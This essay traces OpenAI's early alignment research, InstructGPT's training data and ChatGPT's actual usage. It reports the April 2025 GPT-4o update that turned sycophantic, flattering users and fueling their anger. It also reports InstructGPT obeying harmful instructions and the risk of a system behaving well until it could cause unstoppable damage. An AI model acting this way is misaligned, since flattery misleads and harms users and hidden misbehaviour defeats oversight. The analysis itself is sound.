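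A general chat assistant fits this definition almost exactly, since users can type anything and ask for as much text as they like. A narrow chatbot could avoid the problem. OpenAI lists measures for making an application safer, such as keeping a person involved, restricting who can use it, filtering its outputs, and limiting its topics or the length of its texts. A shop could have limited its customer service bot to questions about orders and had an employee read the replies before they were sent. A company that wanted to sell a bot for any question would have found most of these limits hard to accept.

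OpenAI treated open-endedness as one important factor in its decision but did not forbid it. Replika and *AI Dungeon*, whose makers were both early testers, let people type what they liked. The makers may have had other safeguards, or OpenAI may have written the rule after seeing how people used such products.

The rule is still evidence that OpenAI did not launch the API as a step towards a general chat assistant, because in 2020 it considered that kind of product the riskiest its customers could build. ChatGPT has the properties listed as risky in the rule, though OpenAI could run the filters and monitoring itself for its own product.

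OpenAI's concern was that people would use the model to harm others. Its examples of forbidden uses are harassment, deliberate deception, radicalization, spam and astroturfing (faking popular support). It also banned uses that cause emotional or psychological harm, which could cover a chatbot that is bad for the person talking to it. But neither the examples nor the suggested measures deal with a user who comes to depend on a chatbot or believes its flattery. Limits on length and topic, for example, make spam harder to produce but don't prevent flattery in a short, on-topic reply.

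### The alignment team advertises for staff

Around the beginning of October 2020, a few months after the launch, Paul Christiano posted *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, a job notice for his OpenAI team, formerly called Reflection. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had just accepted the team's summarization paper.

Christiano gives a commercial reason for the work. GPT-3's misalignment "matters to OpenAI's bottom line" because OpenAI was already selling access to the model. By misalignment he means that GPT-3 was trying to predict the next word of internet text, when customers would be much better off with a model that was trying to help them.

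He also says that success would directly reduce existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. GPT-3 resembled what he calls prosaic AGI, a human-level system that developers might build by scaling up known methods. The team could study the real problem on an existing system without guessing what a future one would look like. He says the work on GPT-3 is "not meant to be a warm-up problem".

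The two reasons support each other only if the same work serves both, and the team's division of effort suggests that most of it did not:

| Share of effort | Work | Who needed it in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Applying basic alignment methods to the API | API customers |
| 60% | Training models on tasks too hard for people to judge, such as summarizing more text than a trainer has time to read | Mainly people supervising more capable systems later |
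| 20% | Conceptual research, and experiments in which people debate each other | Mainly researchers |

The team had seven members, so its work on the API was equivalent to that of about one and a half people. About 70 others supplied the human input for training.

For the largest share, the team used weaker models that read short passages to help people supervise stronger models that read long ones. This is close to the recursive reward modeling in DeepMind's 2018 agenda. The team chose to work on summaries of whole books because people couldn't check the results unaided, though a publisher might have paid for them.

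A company has a commercial reason to fix the faults its customers notice, but less reason to fix those they cannot detect, such as a plausible mistake in the summary of a book they have not read. Christiano's remark about the bottom line therefore applies best to the first 20%. He expected ideas to move from conceptual research to prototypes and then to real products, and described this process as practice for building alignment into far more powerful systems, whether at OpenAI or elsewhere. Under this plan, the team would use the API to learn how to put a safety method into use.

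The hiring notice was meant to attract applicants, and it appeared on forums whose readers worry about AI risk. Those readers might have suspected that a company would ignore its safety team, and the remark about the bottom line showed them that people at OpenAI had a reason to care about the results. Christiano also quoted praise for the summarization work from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, though a member of the team added in the comments that Yudkowsky still thought the team "pretty doomed".

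### A customer who wanted a text predictor

A commenter called jbash objected to the whole idea of trying to make the model help. He doubted that OpenAI could define "helping", and thought the attempt might do more harm than good. He could imagine paying for the best possible text predictor, but not for one "muddied with whatever idea of 'helpfulness' you might have". He did not want OpenAI or its code making that decision for him.

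His complaint has some merit. Someone who buys a text predictor can get very different kinds of text from it by changing the prompt. A model trained to be helpful reflects other people's decisions about tone, length and what to leave out, which the buyer may not be able to identify.

Another commenter agreed that software meant to be helpful had a poor record, and mentioned Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered unwanted help in Microsoft Office. But he thought Christiano's problem was harder than getting a couple of users to call a feature helpful and the boss to agree to ship it. Christiano was trying to define helpfulness in a way that a machine learning system could learn.

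Christiano's own, more modest reply was that imitating a person who is trying to be helpful is better than imitating one who is writing an article on the internet, even though "helpful" is hard to define. He granted that this was not completely obvious. GPT-3 would be better for anyone who wanted to predict internet text, but only a minority of API applications had that goal.

He gave no figures for this, but later events mostly support him. In January 2022, OpenAI switched the API's default model to InstructGPT, which its alignment researchers had trained to follow instructions. Fortune (2022) reported Jan Leike's claim that beta customers much preferred InstructGPT's responses. Leike, who had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, helped lead the project, so he was not neutral. Customers could still choose GPT-3, so jbash would have kept the product he wanted.

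He would have lost it later, because OpenAI set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002 and babbage-002, successors to GPT-3 that were not trained to follow instructions. Both are on a list of older models whose use was declining, and OpenAI recommends replacing them with newer models that are trained to follow instructions. Both models were also small and old by then, so the decline does not show that nobody would buy a modern text predictor.

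### Did the API bring usefulness and safety together?

Christiano's notice mentions revenue and existential risk within a few lines of each other, but researchers had connected usefulness with safety before the API launched. The DeepMind agenda of 2018 required aligned agents to be as cheap and capable as others, and in September 2019 Ziegler and colleagues justified their work in terms of both capability and safety.

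It is more plausible that the launch changed who was supposed to benefit. In 2019, the argument from capability was about technical problems in training language models. Solving them would help researchers first, and other people only through what the researchers built. In the 2020 notice, API users benefit, and OpenAI benefits because they pay.

The research had mentioned users since 2017, but they were hypothetical, so the researchers had to guess what they would ask for. From June 2020, OpenAI's API had real customers, who wrote their own prompts and could switch to another provider.

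The launch also put OpenAI under the competitive pressure that Christiano had described in his 80,000 Hours interview. Its managers would now have a reason to drop a safety method that made the product worse.

The researchers' writing did not change all at once. In September 2020, almost three months after the launch, Stiennon and colleagues still gave alignment with the designer's preferences as their main motivation. Christiano, who co-wrote that paper, wrote the hiring notice within weeks of it. He may have changed his emphasis because a job advertisement has different readers from a conference paper, so the notice alone is weak evidence that he had changed his mind about whom the work was for. The choice of training data in the team's next project is better evidence.

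### InstructGPT and the prompts it learned from

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presents InstructGPT as a product of the company's alignment research and reports that the first version went on the API in January 2021. This was about three months after the hiring notice. That version was trained only on demonstrations, which are answers written by labelers, and used no reward model. It imitated people who were trying to be helpful, as Christiano had suggested in his reply to jbash.

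Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the full method. The 20 authors include Christiano and Leike, and also Peter Welinder, who had co-written the API announcement. So by 2022 people from the research side and the product side had signed the same paper. The training had three steps:

1. Labelers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
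2. For another 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs, and the reward model learned from all of them.
3. Reinforcement learning raised the policy's score on about 31,000 further prompts, with a KL penalty as in the earlier work.

API customers supplied most of the prompts for the rankings and all of those for reinforcement learning. Labelers had to write almost nine in ten of the prompts for the demonstrations, because customers rarely sent instructions to the ordinary GPT-3 models. People who know they are using a text predictor instead write the beginning of a text for it to continue. OpenAI asked labelers to base some of their prompts on the uses that people had described when they applied for access to the API, so these applications influenced the model before customers had a version that could follow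 instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues sorted the customers' prompts by type of use:

| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation, such as writing a story or an advertisement | 45.6% |
| Open question answering, with no source text | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering, from a source text | 2.6% |
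| Extracting information | 1.9% |

Summarization, the task OpenAI had tested most thoroughly with human feedback, made up about 4% of prompts. Chat was twice as common, but still well behind generation. Chat prompts averaged 386 tokens, compared with 130 for generation, so chat accounted for roughly 18% of the text in the prompts.

"Chat" in this table refers to a format in which the customer wrote the start of a conversation, usually with a description of the character the model should play, and the model supplied the next line. Ouyang and colleagues give invented examples based on real use, such as a friendly assistant dealing with a cancelled subscription, a sarcastic bot called Marv and an enlightened Buddha. A simple request for a story or for book recommendations counted as generation or brainstorming. People now make such requests in a chat window, so the 8.4% understates how much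 of this demand a chat assistant could serve.

The table shows the variety of things that people with access tried, in their own phrasing, but it doesn't measure what businesses paid for. All the customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page where they could try out the models, and OpenAI left out text sent by customers' finished products, such as a shop's chatbot. It also took at most 200 prompts from each user and removed those that began in the same way. By March 2021, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins allowing customers to fine-tune GPT-3*, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. Finished products probably accounted for most of these words.

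More than half of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas. OpenAI was training its next model mostly on requests like these, while its reviewers were wary of finished applications that let anyone make such requests.

### What the labelers preferred

Labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. The second comparison is more relevant to customers who knew how to write prompts. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the examples alone closed about half of the gap between the two models. Much of InstructGPT's benefit was therefore that customers no longer needed this skill, as Brockman had promised in 2020.

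Labelers even preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the full-sized GPT-3. To find out what the reward model added, Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations, and labelers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. A second group of labelers, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group. This suggests that the model had not just learned the habits of a few people, although the second group was hired through the same companies.

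Training on customers' prompts seems to have mattered. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. Labelers preferred these models to the demonstration-trained model less than 30% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues think this is partly because academic datasets tend to contain tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, whereas customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. InstructGPT had an advantage in this test because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. But OpenAI's customers had written those prompts, and a model that did well only on academic tasks would have been less useful to them.

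The results on safety were mixed. On tasks where the answer should come only from a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When instructed to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that instruction the advantage disappeared. When researchers told the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

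A model that is better at following instructions is also better at following harmful ones, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. Leike likewise told Fortune that someone could very easily teach the system to be more racist or sexist. Usefulness and safety had mostly gone together in the summarization work, but they could conflict once the models had real users, some of whom want harmful things.

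The computing figures support the 2018 argument that safety methods must be competitive. The two training stages for the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. This comparison leaves out the labelers' wages. Training on feedback also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this loss by mixing in more of GPT-3's original kind of training, but could not eliminate it. They call such a loss an alignment tax and warn that developers might not adopt a method with a high tax.

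### Following intent, and whose intent it was

Ouyang and colleagues aim to train models to act in accordance with the user's intention, a phrase they take from the DeepMind agenda. The explicit part of that intention is the instruction, and the implicit part includes staying truthful and not being biased, toxic or otherwise harmful. The researchers also describe their aim as making models helpful, honest and harmless, following researchers at Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff.

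The implicit part of this definition does not fit every user. Most people who ask for a summary also want it to be accurate, even if they don't say so, but someone who asks for an insulting message about a colleague does not want a polite one. Refusing may be right, but it protects the colleague and goes against what the user intends. Leike and colleagues had set aside the question of when an agent should disobey its user. Ouyang and colleagues count harmlessness as part of the user's intention, which makes the conflict between the two harder to see.

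OpenAI changed its instructions to the labelers during the project. When they were producing training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. They could still prefer an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was something like medicine, law or therapy. The reward model was therefore trained on judgments that put the user's wishes first, which helps explain why InstructGPT carried out harmful instructions.

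The researchers considered training the model to refuse some requests, but worried that it might also refuse harmless ones, which customers would dislike. They also noted that the acceptable level of risk differs between applications, and thought customers would probably need to be able to adjust what a model refuses.

For borderline cases, labelers had to ask which output they would rather receive from a "customer assistant" who was trying to help them. They also recorded whether each output would be inappropriate for such an assistant. They applied this standard to stories and lists as well as to chat, so they judged every answer as if it came from an assistant talking to a customer, even though only 8.4% of the prompts were chat.

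Ouyang and colleagues write that the model was aligned to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", not to human values in general. The labelers were about 40 contractors, chosen partly because they agreed with the researchers in a screening test. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Almost all the prompts were in English.

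InstructGPT sometimes answered a simple question by saying that there was no single answer and then listing several, even when one was clearly right. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from telling labelers to reward humility about what the model knows. A customer who wanted a plain answer could instead get one shaped by OpenAI's view of modesty, and jbash had not wanted OpenAI to make that kind of decision for him.

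API customers influenced the model mainly through their prompts, which determined the tasks it practised. Labelers had to guess from the prompt alone what the customer had meant, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelers could guess wrong. The customers were often developers writing on behalf of people who would later use their products. Labelers had instructions to rank an output lower if it was more likely to harm these end users. Neither the developers nor the end users rated the answers in the main evaluation.

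## How chat assistants are used, compared with what was expected

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people had registered by 5 December. By July 2025 about 700 million accounts were active each week, and they sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 per account. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and sorts a large sample of messages by what people wanted. Six of its seven authors worked at OpenAI, which gave them data that outsiders cannot get.

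The prompts OpenAI used to train InstructGPT came mostly from people trying out a model on a web page for developers. ChatGPT's users are much closer to the general public, so their messages better show whether people wanted the uses researchers named between 2017 and 2020.

### How OpenAI sorted the messages

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025 and picked one message from each. They covered only plans for individuals. They excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, and users who were not logged in, gave their age as under 18, or had opted out of having their messages used for training.

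No researcher read the messages. A program first removed personal details. A language model then assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context. To check the model, three people sorted 149 messages from a public collection of conversations with another chatbot. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.56 against the people's most common answer, and the people scored 0.47 against each other. Many messages fit more than one category, so a difference of a point or two between categories means little.

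A conversation of 200 messages seems to have been as likely to be sampled as a conversation of two, and each contributed one message. If people discuss some subjects at much greater length than others, the shares understate those subjects.

### What people ask for

The 24 categories form seven broad topics. The table shows the five for which Chatterji and colleagues describe the change over a year.

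| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (tutoring, how-to advice, ideas, health and fitness) | about 29% | about 29% |
| Writing (editing, letters, translation, fiction) | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help (programming, calculation, data analysis) | 12% | about 5% |
| Multimedia, mainly images | 2% | just over 7% |

Practical guidance depends on the person who asks, whereas information should be the same for everyone. For example, the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon are information, while a training plan for a runner's own level of fitness is practical guidance.

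Tutoring and teaching make up 10.2% of messages, and general how-to advice another 8.5%. None of the early research texts lists teaching among its uses. OpenAI's business side came closer to anticipating it, because Quizlet, which makes study aids, was one of the first companies to try the API. The nearest early equivalent to teaching and how-to advice was question answering, which Stiennon and colleagues listed among future tasks in 2020.

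The early lists consist mostly of work that a system would do for someone, such as answering emails or writing a novel. Chatterji and colleagues also classified the messages by whether they asked for this kind of work. Over the whole period, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% did neither, such as those that only expressed a feeling. By late June 2025, the split was about 52%, 35% and 14%.

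Fine-tuning from human feedback requires people to recognize a good output. Someone who asks for a shorter version of their own letter can judge the result at a glance, but someone who asks why their knee hurts usually can't, because they don't already know the answer. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers proposed giving evaluators tools for judging such answers. Within five years, hundreds of millions of people were asking a chat assistant questions without any such tools.

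Most use is unrelated to work. Work messages dropped from 47% of the total in June 2024 to 27% a year later, although their number more than tripled, to 716 million a day. Their share fell mainly because existing users changed their habits, and much less because new users had different interests. The early researchers had named some household uses, including ordering food and choosing music, but their more ambitious examples were jobs, and the API's customers were businesses and developers.

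### Summaries, letters and code

OpenAI put most of its early experimental effort into summaries. How often people now ask for them is hard to determine, because the usage data group them with arguments in one category, "argument or summary generation". That category made up about 3.6% of messages over the year, out of about 28% for all writing. The rest of the writing messages were for editing or criticizing the user's own text (10.6% of all messages), personal letters and messages (8%), translation (4.5%) and fiction (1.4%).

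This 3.6% is close to the 4.2% of InstructGPT's prompts that asked for summaries, but the two categories are different. The classifier's instructions define the ChatGPT category as arguments or summaries on topics the user has not supplied in detail, such as summarizing the Book of Matthew or writing an essay about Abraham Lincoln. Someone who pastes in an article and asks for the main points is doing what Stiennon and colleagues tested, but the classifier may well label that as editing, whose examples include a request to shorten a paragraph. Summaries of supplied text could therefore account for less than 3.6% or for several times that share.

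Chatterji and colleagues also report that about two-thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to modify text the user has provided. That figure includes the summary category, whose definition mostly covers new text. Without it, the share is about 54%, still more than half. The early texts mention few requests to edit text apart from translation, which appears in the 2020 list.

The email example in DeepMind's 2018 agenda matches actual use well, since personal letters and messages are among the larger categories. Software engineering, which the agenda also lists, accounts for only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, but Anthropic found that programming made up about a third of work-related conversations with its assistant, Claude. Chatterji and colleagues think the two products attract different users and that much programming has moved from the chat window to the API and to agents that write code on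 their own.

### Personal conversation

Only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages are about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% are games and role play. An article in the *Harvard Business Review*, however, ranked therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI in 2025. It drew its examples from Reddit and other websites, where people are more likely to describe emotional conversations than routine tasks such as correcting a cover letter, so the ranking is weak evidence of how common such conversations are.

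The 1.9% figure probably understates companionship. The classifier puts "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" under role play, a chat about how someone's day went under greetings, and a request for tips on stress under health. People who checked its work put more messages under self-expression than it did. The study also leaves out minors, and its sampling gives a long conversation no more weight than a short one.

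ChatGPT received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 1.9% of them is about 50 million. That share may be a good guide to how most people use the product, but not to how many people could come to harm.

The early texts discussed dialogue more than these figures would suggest. People did come to make nearly all these requests through chat, but most of the requests are for something other than conversation, such as a recipe or a corrected essay. For the Alexa socialbots, by contrast, a long conversation was the goal.

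### Usage in 2026

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than one billion users. Guidance, writing and information-seeking are still the three leading uses, and multimedia has reached 7.8% of messages. The title suggests that people have moved from asking questions to getting tasks done, but the main figure behind it compares two settings and doesn't establish a change over time: people are more than twice as likely to ask for a finished product at work as outside work. The share of such requests had fallen from a little under half to about 35% between July 2024 and June 2025. Outside work, asking is still the largest category.

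OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and other use followed past trends in the first quarter of 2026. At work, people still used ChatGPT most to create written and visual material, though the share of such requests was falling as more specialized tasks grew. Health-related documentation was among the fastest-growing workplace tasks.

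Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use of Claude's chat service also rose, from 35% of conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Some students were on winter break in the second period, and an influx of new users brought in more casual ones. Work made up the remaining 46% or so in both periods. Anthropic and OpenAI define work differently, so the gap between Claude and ChatGPT is approximate.

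OpenAI now publishes its usage figures regularly. *Signals individual data* (2026) extends to September 2026 and excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so it probably understates business and technical use. The accompanying *Data Dictionary* gives the sample as 100,000 messages a month, which is plenty for estimating worldwide shares, but figures for small regions are much less certain.

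### Did anyone name a general assistant?

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of people who signed up between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after joining, they sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many of the 53 kinds of task that OpenAI distinguishes. Many people evidently come for one purpose and find others later. A separate product for each task would make it harder to find new uses, because users would have to know in advance what they needed.

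None of the texts from 2017 to 2020 describes one assistant that the general public would use for everything. DeepMind's agenda comes closest in breadth, but it discusses a single user with their own agent. OpenAI offered its API for almost any task in English, but it expected other companies to turn the model into products. Its reviewers were wary of open-ended products.

By February 2026, OpenAI (2026) was citing ChatGPT's use outside work as evidence that AI was functioning more as "a general-purpose assistant". According to OpenAI's June 2026 figures, more than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English, led by Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, whereas InstructGPT was trained on prompts that were almost all in English.

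### Users' ratings as training data

ChatGPT's users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a sample of one in 10,000 conversations from June 2024 to June 2025, Chatterji and colleagues found about 60,000 replies that a user had rated and then followed with another message. This implies roughly 600 million such ratings across all conversations in a year. By contrast, Stiennon and colleagues had trained their summarization models on about 65,000 comparisons.

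Jaques and colleagues concluded in 2019 that explicit votes were too rare to be much use. Votes are still rare, at very roughly one for every thousand messages, but hundreds of millions of users produce a large number of them. OpenAI had already offered learning from users to API customers in 2020, and teams at eBay and Facebook had planned for it before that.

Of the ratings in the sample, 86% were thumbs up, but this is hard to interpret because users choose when to vote and those who gave up on ChatGPT no longer do. Chatterji and colleagues also used a model to infer satisfaction from users' next messages. Self-expression did best, with more than seven satisfied reactions for every dissatisfied one, compared with 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia. These ratios are rough, since the classifier agreed with human judges only slightly better than chance. The order may reflect how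 easily users can spot a failure, such as a program that crashes or a picture with the wrong number of people in it. A sympathetic reply to someone complaining about a colleague doesn't fail as obviously, even when the complaint is unfair.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI trained a version of its model GPT-4o partly on these ratings and had to withdraw it within days. The model had become sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions.

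OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, it trains the model to imitate good responses, then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and that users like. The weight given to each of these reward signals affects how the model behaves.

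The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift worse. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations increases sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

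A change of weights alone could do this, even if neither signal becomes less accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a user shares a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal and 2 points lower on the signal from users' ratings. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the frank reply leads by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and training makes flattery more common.

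### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who talked to it said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy.

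Managers gave the favorable numbers more weight than a few people's impressions, a decision OpenAI later called a mistake. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

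OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. Offering a choice may not help with sycophancy, since someone who enjoys flattery can choose a more flattering personality.

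The over-optimization that Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 was easier to detect because labelers disliked the results. In April 2025, OpenAI also asked people during a trial before release, and they liked the model. What users preferred while reading conflicted with what they would want on reflection or after a few weeks, and more ratings of the same kind would not have exposed the conflict.

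In the GPT-4o episode, nobody was trying to misuse the model. Christiano's earlier worry about systems that learn to win users' approval therefore fits the episode better than the 2020 impact statement, which named persuasion and dependence only as aims of malicious actors. OpenAI's safety checks in 2025 also emphasized misuse. The ones that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, along with risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

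None of the early texts treats flattery as a possible product fault. By 2025 the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, and OpenAI promised to treat personality and other behavioral problems as grounds for stopping a launch. The software developer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's report to the account an engineering team writes after a service outage, except that the fault was an "AI personality bug" (Willison, 2025).

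OpenAI also admits that it had not paid enough attention to people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it says it had not seen as much even a year earlier. The 1.9% of messages about relationships and personal reflection may not include all such requests, because a question about whether to stop a medication or leave a job can count as health or how-to advice. Flattering the user in answer to questions like these may do more damage than in many conversations about feelings.

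### Emotional reliance

Two studies of ChatGPT and emotional well-being, published by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025, tested the warning about dependence more directly. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than three million conversations, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. Such a group can't be seen in an average over all messages, such as the 1.9% reported by Chatterji and colleagues.

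The two teams also ran a randomized trial with 981 people, who used ChatGPT for four weeks and sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

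Across the different voices and topics, people who used ChatGPT more each day reported more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less contact with other people. The researchers did not assign how much people used it, so the trial cannot show that heavy use caused these problems. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. The comparisons between groups are better evidence of cause, and their results were mixed. People using voice at first seemed less lonely and dependent than people using text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Talking about personal topics slightly increased loneliness and tended to lower dependence, compared with free choice of topic.

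Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without it. The trial also lasted only four weeks, which is a short time for a habit to form. ChatGPT is an ordinary assistant, so if it does increase dependence in some participants, that effect could be unintended.

### Human preferences among other training signals

A model of human judgments is now one source of reward among several. Chatterji and colleagues describe three common ways to train a chatbot after it has learned to predict text: imitating ideal responses, reinforcement learning against a model that grades responses, and reinforcement learning against a function that checks whether the answer is right. The third suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check a solution without a labeler. Developers can also replace labelers with another language model that compares outputs,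 a method called AI feedback. It is cheaper, but it passes on the judging model's errors. Human comparisons remain most useful for qualities with no answer key, such as tone, clarity and taste, and researchers were still publishing improvements to reward models in 2026. Flattery is also hardest to tell from good service when judging these qualities. According to OpenAI, the trouble in the GPT-4o episode came from the balance between user ratings and the stronger primary signal they were added to.

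### Why the logs can't explain the demand

ChatGPT combined a capable model, training on human feedback and a free chat window that anyone could use without learning to write prompts. All three reached the public on the same day. Researchers cannot use the usage logs to separate their effects, because the logs include no group that used the same chat window with a model not trained on human feedback, or the same trained model in a form that only developers could use.

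OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in its API in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, and nothing like ChatGPT's growth followed. So training on human feedback was not enough by itself to create mass demand. But the API was a paid service for developers, while ChatGPT was free, open to everyone and launched with a newer model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the chat format, the price or the model.

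Ouyang and colleagues better isolated the effect of the training by having labelers compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 at the same size. Their results show that the training improved individual answers, but not how many people would have stopped using a chat assistant without it. A slightly worse answer may still be worth having, or it may be bad enough to make a person give up.

New abilities affect what people do with chat assistants. When ChatGPT gained better image generation in the spring of 2025, multimedia messages rose sharply, and their share stayed well above its earlier level after the initial excitement passed. But Chatterji and colleagues also found that messages per user kept growing among people who had signed up at the same time. They offer two explanations: the models were improving while people slowly discovered new uses for what the models could already do. They do not estimate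 how much each contributed.

Continued use is also weak evidence of benefit. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that American users would want $98 to give up generative AI for a month. A student might ask that much because they have learned a subject with ChatGPT or because they can no longer write an essay without it. Anthropic (2026) says in its June usage report that it had lacked a view of Claude's impact outside people's sessions. In April it started a survey that asks users how AI is changing their work. A survey can capture effects that the logs miss, but only if users notice them, and users who have been flattered into a bad decision may not realize it.

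## What the participants said afterwards

Several people involved in the early research have since described what the researchers expected, but mostly after ChatGPT became famous. By then they could gain credit by saying they had foreseen its success, or avoid blame by saying they hadn't. The table lists the main witnesses and what each had at stake.

| Witness | When they spoke | Work in 2017–2020 | Interest in the answer |
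|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | January and late 2023 | OpenAI; co-wrote the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers | Critics blamed his work for speeding up AI |
| Dario Amodei | 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI; co-wrote the same papers and helped direct GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Runs Anthropic, which sells large models and presents itself as putting safety first |
| John Schulman | 2023 and later | OpenAI co-founder; reinforcement learning | Led the team that developed ChatGPT |
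| Jan Leike | March 2023 | DeepMind; worked on the 2017 paper and the 2018 agenda | Led OpenAI's alignment team |
| Sandhini Agarwal | March 2023 | OpenAI; policy | Helped judge whether ChatGPT was safe to release |
| Liam Fedus | March 2023 | Google | Worked on ChatGPT |

Of these six, only Christiano, Amodei and Leike wrote any of the four early papers. The other three are better sources on what people at OpenAI expected in late 2022 than on what the method's developers had expected five years earlier.

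### Christiano's reasons for the work

Christiano (2023), who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021), defends his work on human feedback in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. He writes that since 2015 he had thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to evaluate what a model does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble eventually, because consequences are hard to judge and because a system might behave well until it could cause damage too quickly for anyone to stop it.

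He wanted to work on remedies, such as amplification, for the deeper problems of training on human judgments. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to had no interest in those problems because they thought training on such expensive data was impractical. A working version would answer that objection and give later research something to build on.

The documents of the time support this account. The 2019 paper treats human feedback as groundwork for amplification and debate. In his 2020 hiring notice, Christiano assigned most of his team's effort to tasks too hard for people to judge. Both were written before ChatGPT, when he had no need to defend the work.

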